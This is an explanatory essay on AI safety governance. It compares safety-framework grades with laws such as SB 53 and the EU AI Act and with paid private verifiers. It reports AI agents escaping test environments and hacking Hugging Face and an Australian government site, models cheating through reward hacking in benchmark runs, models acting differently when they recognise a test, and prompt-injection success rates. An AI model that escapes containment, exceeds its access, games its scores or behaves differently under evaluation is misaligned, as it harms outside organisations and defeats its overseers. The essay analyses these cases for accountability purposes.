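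On the same day, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. One benchmark measures reward hacking, or exploiting a loophole to get a good score without completing the task. The results below come from the tracker and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

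| Model | Developer's framework grade, July 2026 | Share of runs in which the model cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | C+ | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | B- | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | B- | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | C | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | C | 18.6% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | D | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | C | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, so the two companies with the best framework grades also did best here, though in the opposite order. Further down the ranking, the grades predict the results much less well. Google has one framework and one grade, but its models cheated in between 8% and 63% of runs. One Google model did worse than the model from xAI, whose framework received a lower grade.

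The order changed again on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were the most resistant, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable, and attackers compromised it 94.3% of the time.

Gray Swan funds its own public tests, controls what it publishes and has a conflict-of-interest policy (Gray Swan, 2026). It also carries out private evaluations for AI companies and developed twelve of its benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's poor result on prompt injection is weak evidence that the partnership did not lead to lenient treatment.

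Framework grades and model tests cover different parts of a company's conduct, so their results can differ without either being wrong. A company might write strict rules for a future model and still release a poorly protected one today. It might also keep a dangerous model secure and unreleased, which no public test would show. Model tests can also mislead, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in joint work that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave.

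### Break-ins by models from the two highest-graded companies

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents left a controlled environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies.

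Anthropic and OpenAI ranked first and second in the July Index. The Future of Life Institute had stopped gathering evidence for it on 3 June, so its reviewers could not have considered the Hugging Face break-in. A critic could conclude that the grades were misleading, or even that companies with better grades are more dangerous.

Chance alone does not explain the pattern very well. If two of the nine companies in the Index had such incidents at random, there would be a 1 in 36 chance that they were the top two. But nine companies are too few to separate the effect of good safety practices from other things the leaders share. Anthropic and OpenAI build some of the most capable models, which are better at breaking into computers. They also test a great deal. The Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with solid evaluations of autonomous research and scheming, and OpenAI with strong external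 testing. A company that runs more tests with powerful agents gives the agents more chances to escape, even if each test is safer than a rival's.

Companies also differ in how many of their incidents they discover and announce. In the same Index, Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing and OpenAI a B-, while five of the nine companies received a D or lower, as the Future of Life Institute reports. An invented example shows how much this could matter:

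| | Break-ins in a year | Discovered | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Company B | 20 | 4 | 1 |

Company B is twice as dangerous by this measure, but newspapers would report six times as many incidents at Company A. If raters lowered grades in proportion to announced incidents, they would also give Company A a reason to announce fewer.

The public record probably depends on disclosure. ITPro reports that the Hugging Face revelations prompted a wave of admissions about similar behaviour, including the hacking of an Australian government website. In November, California sued OpenAI and alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 involving a "loss of control". A developer that no state has investigated may have fewer known incidents simply because nobody has compiled them.

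These incidents show that a company can top the ranking without having its models under control, since a single serious break-in is enough to establish that. Companies with better grades could still be safer on average. The Index's reviewers had not claimed that the top-ranked companies had their models under control, and they gave no company more than a C+ overall.

An incident alone also doesn't establish what went wrong, because the damage to Hugging Face would be the same under any of three explanations. The framework may have neglected agents that a company uses internally, in which case raters should have given it a lower grade. Staff may have ignored a good rule, which a compliance review could detect. Or staff may have followed every rule, but the safeguards were too weak. A framework grade bears mainly on the first explanation.

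Even a test of the relevant behaviour may not show whether a company has solved the problem. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes the Hugging Face break-in as a prominent case of reward hacking. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra now has the best score on that behaviour, and OpenAI may have trained the tendency out of its newer models. But Gray Swan measured it in 25 scenarios, and agents working together for days on a difficult task could still behave differently.

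Embedded evaluators could provide better evidence if they counted incidents the same way at several companies, including those with poor grades. They would need to calculate break-ins per agent run and record how serious each break-in was. Researchers could then compare framework grades with conduct without relying on companies to decide which incidents become public.

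## What the law can compel and a grade cannot

Evaluators need a frontier developer's permission to work inside it, and organizations that grade safety frameworks rely on what the company publishes or volunteers. But a government can demand documents, fine a company and ask a judge to stop a practice. California's SB 53 has applied to the largest developers since January 2026, the EU gained the power to enforce its AI rules in August 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

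### What the three laws require

The table follows METR's guide to these laws, except for the New York and EU fines, which come from the RAISE Act and Article 101 of the EU AI Act. An operation is one arithmetic step in training a model.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same | Developers of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations and offered in the EU; the AI Office can make exceptions either way |
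| What the framework must contain | Thresholds, safeguards, security of model weights, use of outside parties | The same topics in more detail | How the developer assesses risks, decides whether they are acceptable and assigns responsibility |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
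| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53 does not require a company with a very capable model but little revenue to publish a framework. The company still has to report serious incidents and publish basic information about each new model, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But the law sets fines only for large developers.

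A large developer has to follow its framework and review it every year. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, it must also publish any material change within 30 days, with a short reason. In Europe, signatories of the Code send the full framework to the AI Office and publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Before releasing a model, they also send the office a report that justifies the remaining risk. European officials may therefore know a good deal that raters do not.

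California's deadlines apply to a narrow set of "critical safety incidents". A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and an analysis for the California Legislature shows that late amendments limited some other categories to incidents that cause harm. No one was reported hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI may have had to report the attack under SB 53 only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, which is a separate category. The EU Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, even if no one is injured.

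No federal law had displaced the state laws by autumn 2026. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to override them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had by then opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. In September 2026 he and attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to regulate the largest models, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). If Congress instead overrode the state laws without replacing them, American developers' frameworks would again be largely voluntary.

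### Six differences between a grade and a law

| | Grading | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling companies | Raters can grade them, but they can ignore questions | They must comply if the law covers them |
| Non-public information | What the company agrees to share | Compulsory reports and subpoenas |
| Sanction | A worse reputation | Fines and court orders |
| Speed of revision | Raters can change criteria with each edition | Legislators usually have to pass a new bill |
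| Reach across borders | Any company in the world | Companies that operate or sell where the law applies |
| Democratic authority | Raters appoint themselves | Elected legislators decide |

xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral ignored the survey for the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, and the worst the Future of Life Institute could do was give them fewer marks. The institute had also advised Meta to sign the EU Code, and Meta did not. Under the AI Act, though, a company that stays out of the Code has to show by other adequate means that it meets the same obligations. Meta could refuse the Code without escaping the duties behind it.

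In response to subpoenas, OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure no rater had obtained. But the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the rest of the response as little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The researchers from METR and Redwood, whom OpenAI had invited, saw internal code and spoke to technical staff. A company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to tell the state as little as it can, so invited evaluators may learn more about how a safeguard works even though they cannot compel answers.

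Some of what the state learns never reaches raters. Every three months, large developers have to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. From January 2027 the office must also publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, but ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the data will be anonymised and aggregated. Raters could use the reports to see whether incidents are becoming more common, but not to compare companies.

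An F in the Index did not require xAI to do anything. By contrast, Bonta has asked a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay penalties. An order that stopped a developer from training or testing its most capable models until it improved their containment could cost the company far more than a fine.

Raters can revise their criteria faster than a legislature can amend a law. The institute added indicators on safety incidents to the edition it published in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack. In August, OpenAI proposed amending SB 53, which only the legislature can do, to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. It also wanted stronger protection against models that get round a company's internal controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI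 calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. But companies can plan for a stable rule, and observers can use it to compare conduct from one year to the next.

A rater in the United States can grade a developer in Beijing or Paris as easily as one in San Francisco, but a law's reach depends on where a company operates or sells. The EU can regulate American developers because they want European customers, and California can sue OpenAI in San Francisco over harm abroad. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state's complaint includes an incident in June 2026 in which OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites. Neither the EU nor California would have as much power over a Chinese developer that sold nothing in Europe and had no business in California.

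Raters choose their criteria without asking voters. The Index gives credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence development for now, a political position that many citizens may reject. An elected legislature passed SB 53, and an elected governor signed it. But legislators must compromise. Late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosures. A rater could have kept the stricter standard because it needs no votes.

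### Why a precise promise is legally riskier

SB 53 lets developers write most of the rules that it makes binding, which gives a careful company a reason to promise less.

Suppose Company A promises to release a model only if its safeguards stop 99% of attacks in a specified test, then releases it when they stop 98%. Company B promises "appropriate safeguards" and releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 80%. The attorney general could prove that Company A broke its framework by comparing two numbers. Company B's customers and the public are less well protected, but to prove that Company B broke its framework, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that 80% was not appropriate.

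Company A's lawyers might respond by deleting the 99% figure. SB 53 allows this as long as the company publishes the change and a reason. Anthropic replaced its pause commitment less than two months after the law took effect, and published its reasons. SB 53 can hold a company to a promise while the promise stands, but the company can weaken it before it becomes hard to keep.

SB 53 also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how well they comply with their frameworks. The same late amendments exempted statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A vague framework makes this defence easier, because the company's promises can reasonably be read in more than one way.

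Vague wording in a framework may even reduce protection for staff. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who was eligible for protection. Under the law, employees who assess or manage risks have special protection when they report a serious danger. METR points out that every employee based in California is also protected when reporting a suspected breach of the law, so "illusion" is too strong for employees, though not for contractors. But an engineer outside the risk team may need to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke its framework. That is easier if the framework sets a numerical target that the company missed than if it promises appropriate safeguards.

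Raters reward precision, but a few more percentage points from a nonprofit may matter less to a company than a smaller risk of being sued. Legislators can address vague frameworks more directly by setting a minimum level of detail. The RAISE Act requires more detailed frameworks than SB 53, and the EU Code requires measurable risk tiers. Legislators could also borrow a rule from contract law, under which courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it.

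### OpenAI's ambiguous sentence

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 was about this kind of ambiguity. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards for such a model, meant to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

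*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said neither its tests nor its internal experts had found such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

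The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found them unambiguous.

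OpenAI's interpretation makes some sense as a safety policy, because a model that can hack but cannot work alone for long is less likely to escape control. The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI explained its rule in the same report that announced the release, when it already had a commercial interest in how the rule was read. It could have amended the framework beforehand, as SB 53 permits.

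A ruling against OpenAI might have discouraged cautious classification, however. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company classified the model as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that threshold. If a cautious classification brings binding duties and possible fines, the next company with an uncertain test result has a reason to choose the lower level.

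Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No finding or fine has become public since. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so the law gives the Midas Project no right to sue over the alleged breach itself. A watchdog can therefore make a detailed, public and even correct complaint and still get no answer.

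### Two frameworks at one company

The Midas Project made a further allegation in September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May. Under that framework, OpenAI assesses each new model for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and gives each category a risk level from one to three. The level determines which safeguards it must apply.

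The Midas Project found no such levels in the documents for Astra, GPT-5.6 or the GPT-5.6 preview, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian report based on Fortune's story. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing these assessments.

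OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the basis of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements. The Midas Project objected that the older framework did not separately assess loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack had just made prominent.

This allegation is easier to check than the one in February, because a reader can look for a risk level between one and three. It would still take a legal ruling to decide whether an assessment under one framework can satisfy a commitment in another, and whether OpenAI had promised to publish the levels or only to assign them. Raters face the same difficulty when a company has two frameworks, because a good score for one document is weak evidence of compliance with the other.

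### Fines beside revenue

SB 53 caps the fine for one violation at $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that has just reached the law's $500 million revenue threshold. If a court found one violation for each of the three releases in the September complaint, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million under the law.

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue has a framework that requires a pause, and pausing would cost it $500 million in lost sales. If fines were its only concern, California would have to prove more than 500 violations, at the maximum of $1 million each, to make pausing cheaper. The largest EU fine would be 3% of the developer's revenue, or $600 million. That one fine could make pausing cheaper, but only if the company thought the chance of receiving it was above about 83%, since 0.83 × $600 million is about $500 million.

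So far they have little experience to go on. The AI Office could not begin enforcement until 2 August 2026, and by October no fine against a developer of a general-purpose model was publicly known. Two months is too short to conclude that the office is reluctant, since such an investigation would normally take longer.

Fines of either size are small next to the harms these laws address. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for four advocacy groups, cites Anthropic's November warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident could be so large that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. After such an incident, the developer might be unable to pay a penalty, so the law has to change what companies do beforehand.

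### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and sued OpenAI on 16 November. His two claims rest on laws that are older and broader than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a whole community.

Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so it would take 400 violations to equal one maximum fine under SB 53. But the older law also covers misleading statements to customers and the public, and it does not require the state to show that anybody died or that OpenAI broke a particular sentence of its framework. This may be why Bonta relied on it, although his office has not said so.

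OpenAI had said publicly that its test environments were secure and its monitoring was robust, but in its complaint the state alleges that the company broke its own internal policies, removed protections from models during experiments and missed signs that agents had already escaped in the weeks before the attack. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

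OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state appeared to be singling out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His point has some merit, since Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations. But other companies' failures do not rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own precautions. No court has ruled on either claim.

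The lawsuit followed the watchdog's complaints, but there is no evidence that they caused it. Bonta said he was investigating because of the attack. The February complaint also concerned a different model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's preliminary report on the attack named GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. Enforcing the framework in February might therefore not have prevented the July break-in.

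Private groups have also sued under the Unfair Competition Law. On 12 November four of them, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want to halt further development. The law lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, which could be an obstacle for campaigners whose main concern is a future catastrophe. The complaint quotes the companies' own warnings about AI at length as evidence against them.

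### How graders and the law can help each other

Raters and watchdogs read far more of these documents than a prosecutor's office is likely to. They can point out which commitment a company seems to have missed, and the state can then demand the internal records that would show whether it did. A detailed scoring sheet like SaferAI's would be a useful starting point for an investigator.

The *OpenAI Report Card* grades OpenAI's compliance with a legal text, the agreement that the company signed with California's attorney general when it restructured in October 2025. The agreement gave OpenAI's nonprofit foundation a year to add a director who did not also sit on the board of the for-profit company. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. That made two such directors out of eleven, and the report card concluded that OpenAI had met the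 minimum requirement but not the intent behind it.

The two halves of that verdict deserve different weight. OpenAI had agreed to add one director, so nobody can dismiss that requirement as an outsider's preference. The intent of the agreement is open to interpretation, so the report card's critical view of the company has more influence on that half. If a grader reported the legal minimum separately from its own higher standard, readers could accept the first without the second.

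Closer cooperation between raters and the state could also make companies less open. In 2026 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify outside bodies of a serious incident. Its lawyers might advise against such an answer if they expected the attorney general to quote it. A legal duty to answer the most important questions would solve this better than relying on goodwill, because a company could no longer protect itself by staying silent.

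### Does grading bring laws closer or delay them?

Supporters of grading can argue that it was useful while governments had no rules. In the more than two years between the first safety frameworks and SB 53 taking effect, raters and evaluators compared the frameworks, published their gaps and gave legislators a vocabulary. Grading remains useful under SB 53 because the law does not require a company's thresholds to be low enough, so somebody still has to judge whether its plan is any good. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's minimum requirement as basically to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

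Critics can use the same facts to argue that grading lends credibility to self-regulation. When raters compare companies' own documents, they may encourage legislators to think the main task is to improve those documents. Legislators who see a developer ranked first may also feel less urgency, even if its score is poor. On this view, SB 53 requires so little because it grew out of a voluntary practice that outsiders had already made respectable.

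The strongest version of this criticism does not fit the timing. Governor Newsom vetoed the more demanding SB 1047 in September 2024, before SaferAI or the Future of Life Institute had published its first grades, so those grades cannot explain the veto. No company has scored above a C+ overall in the Index, which is hard to present as proof that companies need no supervision. Critics have a better case against voluntary promises than against grades. Trump resists state laws while praising an accord in which six companies promise internal controls but face no legal penalty for breaking that promise.

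Companies' support for legislation is not a reliable sign that grading has worked either. OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53 in August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the proposal might help prevent a catastrophe but could also hinder OpenAI's competitors. Fortune also reports that OpenAI lobbied against the law in 2025, though Diario TI notes that the company's August 2025 letter to Newsom asked for harmonised rules without naming SB 53. Either way, the attack explains the change in tone better than the Index does.

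Officials also responded to the attack. Within about three months, Bonta issued a subpoena and joined the appeal to Congress, and Newsom ordered research into a "kill switch" for AI agents that escape control. The low grades that raters had published since late 2024 had produced no comparable response. The critics' worry would be more serious if a law let companies reduce their liability by winning a private body's approval, because a lenient assessment could then weaken a duty that the state would otherwise enforce.

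## Private verifiers with a role in law, and who pays them

Several American legislatures have considered giving private assessments legal force. Under these schemes, a form of delegation, a government approves independent verification organisations (IVOs) to certify whether AI developers meet a safety standard. A developer either has to hire an IVO or gains a legal advantage from its certificate. Brundage and colleagues argue that with private auditors, the public would not have to trust companies "grading their own homework" or rely entirely on governments for the necessary expertise.

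In most of these schemes the developer chooses the verifier and pays its fees, so a strict verifier may lose the client. This matters less when a verifier also has a lot to lose by being lenient.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes an idea she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. A regulatory market would work in five steps:

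1. The government sets an outcome instead of a method. For example, a model must not make it more likely that a non-state group could develop a biological weapon than existing tools without AI already do.
2. The government licenses several private regulators, which have to show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every developer hires one of them and meets its technical requirements. A developer in good standing with its private regulator is in good standing with the government, and one without a regulator faces penalties.
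4. The private regulators compete for customers, which gives them a reason to invent cheaper and better tests.
5. The government keeps checking the private regulators, and suspends or revokes the licence of any whose methods fall short.

The scheme is meant to address two gaps in current AI governance. Companies and industry-led standards bodies largely decide how much risk is acceptable, although nobody elected them to. Developers also have no established science for testing for these risks or reducing them. Under a regulatory market, the government would set the acceptable level of risk, and competing firms would invest in the science.

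The closest existing body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. It has no competitors, whereas Hadfield wants several private regulators, partly so that the government can credibly threaten to suspend one of them.

She accepts that private regulators would want to please their customers, but points out that politicians and public officials also have reasons to favour companies, such as campaign donations and the prospect of a job in the industry. A private regulator that loses its licence loses all its customers at once. She concludes that capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, is probably no more likely with private regulators than with public ones, and may be less likely. But she says the integrity of this regulatory model depends entirely on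 how well the government regulates the private regulators.

That is a bigger problem for catastrophic risks than for everyday ones. If two private regulators oversaw driverless cars, the government could compare their customers' accident rates within a year or so. If they oversaw the risk of biological attack, both would probably record zero attacks, even if one was lenient. The government would then have to judge the regulators' tests directly, which takes much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

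### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Hiring a private regulator is compulsory in a regulatory market. The policy researcher Dean Ball drew on the idea for a voluntary scheme, which he aimed at tort law, the law under which injured people sue for compensation. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes the following arrangement:

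1. A legislature authorises a commission to license private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer can choose to seek certification from one of these bodies, which publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer once a year.
3. While the certificate lasts, nobody can sue the developer in tort for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
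4. The protection does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body can withdraw it from a developer that breaks the standards.
5. The commission periodically audits each private body and decides whether to renew its licence.
6. If a private body behaves negligently, for instance by ignoring violations, the commission can revoke its licence. Every developer it certified then loses the protection.

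Ball compares AI to the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, because no company could provide a technology with so many uses if it had to pay for every misuse. He also fears that judges and juries with no expertise would otherwise set the first safety standards through individual lawsuits.

The protection would make it harder for victims to recover their losses. Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital could sue the criminal, who probably has no money, but could sue the developer only by showing gross negligence or worse. Ball suggests softer versions. One would limit full protection to incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage. Another would have courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, but let the hospital present evidence to the contrary.

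A developer would remain liable for its own use of its models. Ball's example is a model that escapes from a company's secure environment and harms outsiders, much as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Certification would therefore not have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit over that attack.

The sixth step is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier. If Company A and Company B share a lax certifier and Company B's model causes a disaster, Company A could lose its protection too. This gives Company A a reason to choose a stricter certifier at the start. But the commission might hesitate to punish a company that may have done nothing wrong, particularly if most of the industry used the same certifier.

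### What governments have adopted

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. In June 2026, OpenAI asked for a similar federal framework that would override state laws on the same risks, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

Connecticut has come closest to the voluntary model. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that a law enacted there in spring 2026 created a multi-year pilot under which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court but not shield it completely. Virginia has only asked a state commission to study the model.

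California's SB 813 would have gone further by shielding developers from tort liability if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, turned his proposal into model legislation and backed the bill. AI Frontiers reports that it failed in the 2026 session. Another California bill, AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would make AI auditors enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report their misconduct.

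In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would go further than any of these states. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the bill divides developers into three groups. All developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to report incidents. Those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and an annual independent audit. The largest would have to hire a licensed IVO for ongoing assessment.

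*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by Rep. Trahan's office, defines an assessment as a review of whether a developer's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate for "achieving acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". An IVO would therefore judge whether a capability threshold was low enough, which California's SB 53 does not require anyone to do. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation per day, according to the office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A 100-day violation could therefore cost up to $100 million, 100 times California's maximum for one violation.

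The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also provides for outside auditors. The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump in September 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord focuses largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Since the accord is voluntary, a company would not break the law by choosing an undemanding auditor.

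### Why a paid verifier might be lenient

The usual defence of auditors paid by their clients is that an established auditor would risk its reputation, and so all its business, by covering up for a single client. Langenbucher lists the conditions under which this defence fails. Outsiders may never find out that the auditor was lenient. One client may provide so much of the auditor's income that keeping that client matters more than protecting its reputation. An auditor that also sells advice to the client has more to lose by disagreeing with the client.

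Frontier AI meets the first two conditions unusually well. A verifier that approves weak safeguards may never be found out if no attacker tests them, and verifiers have very few developers to work for.

The more clients a verifier has, the more profit it risks by giving one of them an undeserved certificate. Suppose a verifier makes $2 million a year in profit from each client, and one threatens to leave unless it gets such a certificate. The verifier loses $2 million a year if it refuses, but if it gives in, it risks its licence and therefore its profit from every client.

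| Number of clients | Yearly profit lost by refusing | Yearly profit lost with the licence | Giving in pays if the chance of losing the licence is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2 million | $20 million | 10% |
| 5 | $2 million | $10 million | 20% |
| 2 | $2 million | $4 million | 50% |
| 1 | $2 million | $2 million | 100% |

The latest AI Safety Index covers nine developers. If five verifiers split them evenly, each would have fewer than two clients, and the threat of losing a licence would deter leniency only if the government caught lenient verifiers more than half the time. So competition among verifiers, which is supposed to produce better tests, also weakens the main sanction against lax verifiers. Verifiers with other customers, or with staff who care about safety for its own sake, would have more reason to refuse a client's request for leniency. A client's threat to switch would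 also fail if every other verifier were equally strict.

### Evidence from credit ratings

Investors used to pay for credit ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the gap to study how this change affected ratings. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds. The difference disappeared once Standard & Poor's charged issuers too and its ratings rose, but they rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

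The pattern is hard to explain if payment had no influence, though the study covers only two agencies and a higher rating is not necessarily wrong.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to securities built from risky mortgages, which then lost much of their value. The issuers had paid for these ratings, but the agencies had also used models that underestimated how many borrowers would default together, and it is difficult to separate the two causes. Langenbucher notes that several laws had referred to the agencies' ratings, which gave issuers a reason to buy them regardless of their quality. A law that requires AI developers to obtain a certificate could guarantee demand in the same way.

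Legislators tightened the rules afterwards. The United States expanded supervision of credit rating agencies and made them publish figures on how their ratings had performed. The EU required the agencies to register, made issuers rotate between them in some cases, and made the agencies liable for intentional or grossly negligent misconduct. Issuers still generally pay for their own ratings.

### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

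The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a change in how auditors are chosen and paid in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Many factories there had to submit a yearly pollution audit from a private auditor they hired and paid themselves.

Working with the state's environmental regulator, they took 473 factories and chose about half of them at random for a new system, which ran for two years:

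- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory had no say.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a payment from the factory.
- A separate team returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other factories kept the old system, and their auditors reported that 7% of them exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution. The independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

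Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between factories, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest ones. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the change came from their incentives and not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

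This is much stronger evidence than anything available on AI audits, because factories were chosen for the new system at random. It does not show which of the changes mattered most, since those factories got all of them at once. A government that copied only the random assignment of auditors might get a much smaller effect.

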